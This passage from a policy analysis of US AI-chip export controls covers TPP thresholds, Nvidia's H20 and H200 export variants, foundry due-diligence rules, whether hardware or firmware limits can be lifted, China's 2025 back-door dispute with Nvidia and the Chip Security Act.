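The comparison probably makes the 2022 rule look more effective than it was, because it includes only chips that Nvidia made. Under that rule, Nvidia could also have exported a B300 with a slower link, which would have reduced the gap in TPP to zero.

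A gap in TPP also says nothing about the speeds that the H20 kept. The first two rows of the table come from Del Sozzo and colleagues, and the other two from Nvidia's published speeds:

| B300's lead | Over the H20 | Over the H200 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 23.6 times | 3.54 times |
| TPP per dollar | 5.16 times | 2.57 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 2 times | 1.7 times |
| Interconnect bandwidth | 2 times | 2 times |

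The H20 was many years behind the best chips for training models. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the tighter rules limited exports to a level of performance that the best chips had passed in 2020. The gap could be closer to two years for a company that mainly uses models to generate text for users.

Even the 23.6 depends on the number format. TPP is based on a chip's best score, and the B300 gets its best score at 4 bits, a format that the H20 and H200 don't support. At 8 or 16 bits, the B300 is about level with the B200, which has a TPP of 36,000. For a developer who doesn't use 4-bit numbers, the B300 therefore has about 15 times the performance of the H20 and 2.3 times that of the H200. IFP had the same problem when it estimated the total American lead over China in computing power. It found that unrestricted American exports of H200s would shrink the lead to between 6.7 and 1.2 times,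 depending on Chinese demand and on how widely developers adopt a 4-bit format.

### Did evasion move from redesign to smuggling?

Defenders of the 2023 metrics can argue that the metrics worked because they forced buyers who wanted fast chips to break the law. Before October 2023, a Chinese company could openly buy an H800, which had the H100's full computing power. Afterwards it had to smuggle chips, use a front company or rent abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) calls the controls "effective" but says they had not entirely prevented diversion, and reports persistent attempts to evade them through intermediaries and shell companies.

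The diversion of restricted chips to China is some evidence that the legal chips were much worse for some purposes, because people don't usually take such risks for something they can buy legally. American investigators began examining Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, in 2024 on suspicion of routing Nvidia chips to China. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), which collects press reports on the case, lists no public charges, so the allegation remains a suspicion. The diversion of TSMC's dies to Huawei is better established.

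Judging by Nvidia's redesigned chips, the 2023 test achieved its purpose. BIS wrote it because the earlier export variants were nearly as good for training as the chips they replaced. Nvidia had given up none of the H100's computing power to satisfy the 2022 test, but it gave up 85% to satisfy the 2023 test, and the resulting chip, the H20, was clearly not close to the H100 for training.

But both Nvidia and AMD went on to make new chips for the Chinese market after the 2023 rule, and Nvidia earned billions of dollars from the H20 while the smuggling was going on. Goujon and Kleinhans had taken the rule to mean that chip makers shouldn't "even bother" designing for China, because later rules would restrict the new chips too. They thought AMD's plans for China versions of its chips had been cut short. The US government did restrict the H20 after eighteen months, through a letter to Nvidia.

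That letter is the main difficulty for the defence, because officials would not have needed it if the metrics had captured everything that mattered. The government restricted the H20 for its memory and interconnect bandwidth, which the 2023 test did not measure.

Part of the explanation is that running models became more important. Developers now put much more computing into the later stages of training, in which a model generates large numbers of answers and learns from their scores. Chips that generate text quickly help with that too. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also widened its stated concern. In 2023 it wrote about the ability to train models, while its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) refers to computing power for "training or running" advanced models. Yet the threshold in the 2026 rule is still a total of TPP, which suits training much better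 than running models.

The January 2026 policy on the H200 added a ceiling on memory bandwidth and ruled out chips designed specially for China by allowing only products already on sale in the United States. BIS could prevent redesign this way only because it had decided to allow a much faster chip.

### Counting transistors

People must also be able to check whether a chip meets the threshold before it ships. BIS can have a laboratory test a finished H200. Foundries such as TSMC, which make chips to other firms' designs, have a harder job because they must decide whether to accept an order before anyone can measure the product.

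In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave foundries a rule of thumb, which was to treat an order as suspicious if the product had more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, whatever the customer said about its speed. By January 2025 BIS had concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limits in 3A090. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of 15,824, which suggests that a chip with the same ratio could reach a TPP of 4,800 with only about 24 billion.

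The 2025 rule describes several reasons why a foundry may not know how fast a chip will be:

- The customer may lie about it.
- The contract may forbid the foundry to analyse the design file, and even with the file, the chip's performance can be hard to work out.
- Another company may do the packaging. A customer could order dies just below the transistor limit and have a packaging company combine them into a product above the TPP threshold.

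BIS therefore turned to properties that are easier to verify. A foundry knows which process it is using and can ask the packaging company how many transistors are in the finished package. Under the 2025 rule, foundries and packaging companies must presume that a chip made with an advanced process belongs in the upper tier of 3A090. They can overcome the presumption if the designer is on an approved list, which began with 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple and Tesla. Designers headquartered in Taiwan or certain allied countries can also qualify if they agree to report to the foundry, which passes the information to BIS. Otherwise, a trusted company must vouch for the transistor count of the finished package.

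TPP remains the legal test, but in practice much now depends on who designed the chip. This is a sensible response to customers who lie, but it loses some of the appeal of a numerical threshold, which was supposed to apply to every chip equally. Two companies could bring identical designs to TSMC, and one might need a licence while the other did not.

The November 2026 rule went further in this direction. According to Morrison Foerster, it leaves foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to overcome the presumption for designers that are neither approved nor authorised, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a report in the South Korean newspaper ETNews, explains that the rule aims to stop Chinese companies from obtaining chips through shell companies in third countries. The rule may reduce business for Samsung's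 foundry and Korean packaging firms, which had used the approved-packager route to process orders from designers in those countries quickly.

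## Whether a limit without a key stays in place and is trusted

Even a well-chosen threshold achieves little if buyers can speed up a chip after delivery. Whether they can do this depends on whether the maker sets the limit in the circuits, in fuses, in firmware or in software on the owner's computer.

### How permanent a limit is

The most permanent way to limit a chip is to leave circuits out. If a die has no units for fast 16-bit arithmetic, or its package has no wiring for some of the links, the owner has nothing to switch on. But a new die is expensive to design, so makers often prefer to disable parts of an existing one.

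Chipmakers can disable units on a chip with fuses. A fuse is a tiny link that the maker changes permanently with a pulse of current, usually while testing the finished die. The chip reads its fuses when it starts and disables the units they mark as off. Software can't restore a blown fuse, but the fuse only stores a setting. If fixed circuits apply that setting, the limit is nearly as permanent as a missing unit, but if firmware applies it, different firmware could ignore it.

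Firmware is easier to change. Makers may store it in read-only memory or in rewritable memory, according to NVIDIA's (2023) release notes for one of its network cards. Data-centre chips generally have some rewritable firmware so that the maker can fix faults after the sale. To stop owners from installing their own version, the maker signs the firmware with a private key, and the chip rejects any firmware without a valid signature. Some chips also have rollback protection, which prevents the owner from reinstalling an older signed version that might not contain the limit. Petrie lists rollback protection among the features a chip needs for offline licensing by firmware.

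A limit that depends on signed firmware therefore has a key, which the maker holds. Nvidia could raise or lower such a limit with an update, and a government could order it to do either. A thief who copied the key could raise the limit on every chip of that model.

A limit is weakest in the driver, the program that lets an operating system use the chip. The driver runs on the owner's computer, so a skilled owner can alter or replace it.

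| Where the maker sets the limit | Who could lift it after the sale | Does a secret key protect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits left out | Nobody | No |
| Fuses that fixed circuits obey | Nobody, unless the maker built in an override | No |
| Signed firmware | The maker, a thief with its key, or someone who finds a flaw in the signature check | Yes |
| Driver software | A skilled owner | Not necessarily |

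A limit without a key does not always last. A driver limit may have no key and still be the easiest to remove, while a firmware limit is harder to remove because a key protects it. The case for fixed limits depends on their being permanent without a key, and only missing circuits and well-designed fuses meet that condition.

Permanence is also a drawback when policy changes, because the limit can't be lifted from chips already sold. When BIS agreed in January 2026 to consider sales of the much faster H200, companies that already owned H20s had to buy new chips to get the higher speed.

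### What Nvidia has disclosed

Nvidia has said little about how it limited its export variants. The Express Tribune and AI Business both carried its November 2022 statement that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the American limit. That wording closely follows the phrase "programmable to have" in the 2022 rule, so Nvidia was claiming to comply with the law as well as describing the chip.

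If the statement is accurate, the limit isn't in the driver, and an owner can't lift it with new firmware. Nvidia could still have used fuses, missing connections or some other method. Neither its data sheet nor Lenovo's product guide describes the method, so those documents don't establish that the limit has no key.

HotHardware guessed in *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban* that the A800 had a lock like the limiter Nvidia put on gaming cards in 2021 to slow cryptocurrency mining. Users had defeated that limiter by 2022, but nobody seems to have publicly restored an A800, H800 or H20 to full speed.

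DeepSeek's experience is some evidence that the H800's limit holds. Its engineers redesigned their model and much of their software around the slow link, and they would have had little reason to do so if they had known how to restore its full speed. But a company that had restored it would have good reasons to keep that secret.

### What a test can show

Anyone with the chip can measure its speed without knowing a secret. A laboratory can time large matrix multiplications in each number format, data copies between chips, and memory reads at full speed. A buyer in China can run the same tests and compare results with other buyers.

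Such tests are less precise than the thresholds, because TPP is a theoretical peak that chips don't reach in practice. If a test reaches 90% of a chip's peak, an H20, with a TPP of 2,368, would score about 2,131. A chip with a TPP of 2,600 would score 2,340, which is below the 2023 threshold of 2,400 even though the chip's TPP is above it. For a chip as close to the threshold as the H20, a tester would also have to establish the number of working units and the clock speed. The H200 is easier to check, since its TPP is about 25% below the January 2026 ceiling.

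A test also measures only how fast the chip runs with its current firmware. It would give the same result whether the chip had permanently lost some speed or the maker had locked that speed behind a signature check.

The January 2026 rule requires tests of H200 shipments. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lets the laboratory choose a representative sample but doesn't specify its size. The size matters if someone has mixed faster chips into a shipment. If 1% of the chips were faster ones, a random sample of 50 would have about a 40% chance of including one, and a sample of 300 about a 95% chance.

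The laboratory must be independent of the exporter, and BIS can revoke its qualification at any time for any reason. These conditions protect the American government against a dishonest exporter. They give less protection to a Chinese buyer who distrusts the American government, because the laboratory must be American and depends on BIS for its qualification.

BIS wants the laboratory to confirm the chips' "functions" as well as their speeds, but every specification the rule lists concerns speed or memory. The rule does not require a search for functions that the exporter left out of the application.

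A hidden function would be very difficult to find. It might respond only to one particular 128-bit number, and a tester making a billion guesses per second would need about 10²² years to try every possible number. Inspecting the circuits would also be difficult, because a single security block in Petrie's embedded off-switch design would take up less than one two-millionth of the H100's transistors. Finding one would probably require the complete design.

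Owners can partly protect themselves by keeping the chips off the internet and watching for unexpected traffic. That should block remote commands, but it wouldn't help against a chip that stops by itself when a licence runs out. Petrie's offline licensing could also arrive as a firmware update, so a chip sold without an off-switch could get one later. An owner can refuse updates, but would then miss security fixes.

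### The dispute over back doors in the H20

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the US government agreed to let H20 sales resume. The regulator asked for an explanation and supporting documents, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). Tang (2025) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* that the regulator was worried someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely.

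Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors for remote access or control. A few days later, it also denied that they had kill switches or spyware. Jensen Huang said in August that the company had made this very clear to China, as 德正 (2025) reported for Deutsche Welle.

The summons initially posed a modest legal threat to Nvidia. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explains that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, and that the relevant fines for a company are at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). A formal cybersecurity review would have been much more serious. In 2023, the American memory maker Micron failed a review that had begun less than two months earlier, and some operators of important infrastructure had to stop using its products. Other companies also became cautious about dealing with Micron.

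State media then put more pressure on Nvidia. *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, demanded "convincing security proofs", according to Reuters' *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, claimed that Nvidia could build a remote shutdown into its chips through a hardware back door.

Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported, citing unnamed sources, that over the previous few weeks Chinese authorities had also sent a range of companies notices discouraging them from using the H20. The guidance was strongest for government and national security work, including work by private companies. Sales of the H20 in China never recovered.

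### What China distrusted

The regulator's statement, which Geopolitechs translated, cited American lawmakers who wanted tracking in exported chips, and unnamed American experts who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was "already mature". It did not describe any flaw found in the H20 itself.

Similar claims had appeared in the American press that spring. Representative Bill Foster, who had designed chips as a physicist, told Reuters that the technology for tracking chips was readily available and that much of it was already built into Nvidia's products. Independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed. Foster also wanted rules to prevent chips without a valid export licence from starting up. These statements gave a Chinese official good reason to ask whether the H20 had a kill switch, though they don't show that it had one.

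Geopolitechs considers the American plans for location checks the main reason for the summons. The timing fits, because the White House's AI Action Plan had recommended exploring such checks only a week earlier. Yet the main bill was meant for faster chips and probably wouldn't have applied to the H20. According to CSIS, the original version covered chips classified under 3A090 and a related entry for computers, and the H20 falls outside 3A090.

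China also had commercial reasons to discourage purchases. Geopolitechs reports that scepticism about the H20 rose sharply after American officials described it as an inferior chip whose sale could curb Huawei's growth in China. Ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security had warned about back doors in foreign chips and suggested that people in sensitive positions use domestic ones. Reuters' *Nvidia H20 chips 'unsafe for China', says Chinese state media* (2025) quotes Yuyuan Tantian as calling the H20 "neither environmentally friendly, nor advanced, nor safe", and only the last of these complaints is about security.

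China's later decisions suggest that security was not the only concern. In January 2026 it allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy H200s, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. If officials had been convinced that Nvidia could shut its chips down remotely, the H200 should have worried them at least as much as the H20. Reuters' sources said that Beijing was balancing its need for AI against support for domestic chips. The security concern may still have been sincere for government and military systems, since the strongest guidance in 2025 was about those.

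Buyers can believe that a chip's fixed limit is real and still distrust the chip. In the dispute over the H20, nobody seems to have doubted that the chip was as slow as Nvidia said. Critics complained that it was too slow and that it might contain something besides the limit.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, the proposal that contributed to the H20 dispute, is now close to becoming law in a milder form. The version introduced in May 2025 would have required location checks within 180 days. CSIS explains that officials would then have studied further mechanisms, including protection against tampering and ways to slow a chip down, and could have required them within two years. A Chinese buyer could reasonably have seen the location check as a first step towards remote control, although the bill prohibited disabling a chip without due process.

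The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose a requirement and more ways to meet it. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a definition of "chip security mechanism" that includes software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, such as periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that the text doesn't require surprise inspections, so a smuggler could prepare for the audits. That is a fair criticism of audits as a defence against smuggling, but for a buyer worried about back doors, an inspector who counts chips is much less intrusive than a chip that reports its own location.

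The strictest option is a chip that responds to signals, or "pings", so that a server can estimate its location. Newsroom America lists inspections and company attestations as the alternatives. CSIS estimates that the necessary firmware would cost under $1 million to develop, plus $2.5 to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 trusted servers around the world. Critics say that users could fake the response, that many data centres have little or no internet connection, and that a chip which "calls home" gives attackers another way in. The last objection is similar to one made against escrow, and it doesn't apply to a fixed limit.

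The Center for AI Safety, an American group campaigning for the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling location checks by software "technically feasible to develop" and says that prototypes already work on the H100. This helps the bill in Congress by suggesting that the requirement is practical, but it also makes it harder for Nvidia to reassure Beijing, because it supports the claim that the technology is mature.

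Nvidia's position has also shifted. In 2025 it distinguished hardware back doors from "optional software features, controlled by the user". Faisal reports that it now plans to require AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for American government audits, though the software isn't a kill switch.

Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the Chip Security Act and two related bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The three bills are to go into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. As of 4 December, lawmakers had not released the final text, and the Chip Security Act was not law.

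China objected to all three bills in July. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, quotes Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, who accused the United States of "blocking and hobbling Chinese companies" and damaging global supply chains. The quoted remarks concern American restrictions in general and do not mention back doors. China would presumably oppose such restrictions whether or not the chips contained a key.

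If the final version covers the same chips as the original, a chip whose fixed limit keeps it outside 3A090 would need no location check, while an H200 sold to China under licence would. Chinese buyers would then have a clearer security reason to prefer the slower chip, though they might still distrust it, as they did in 2025.
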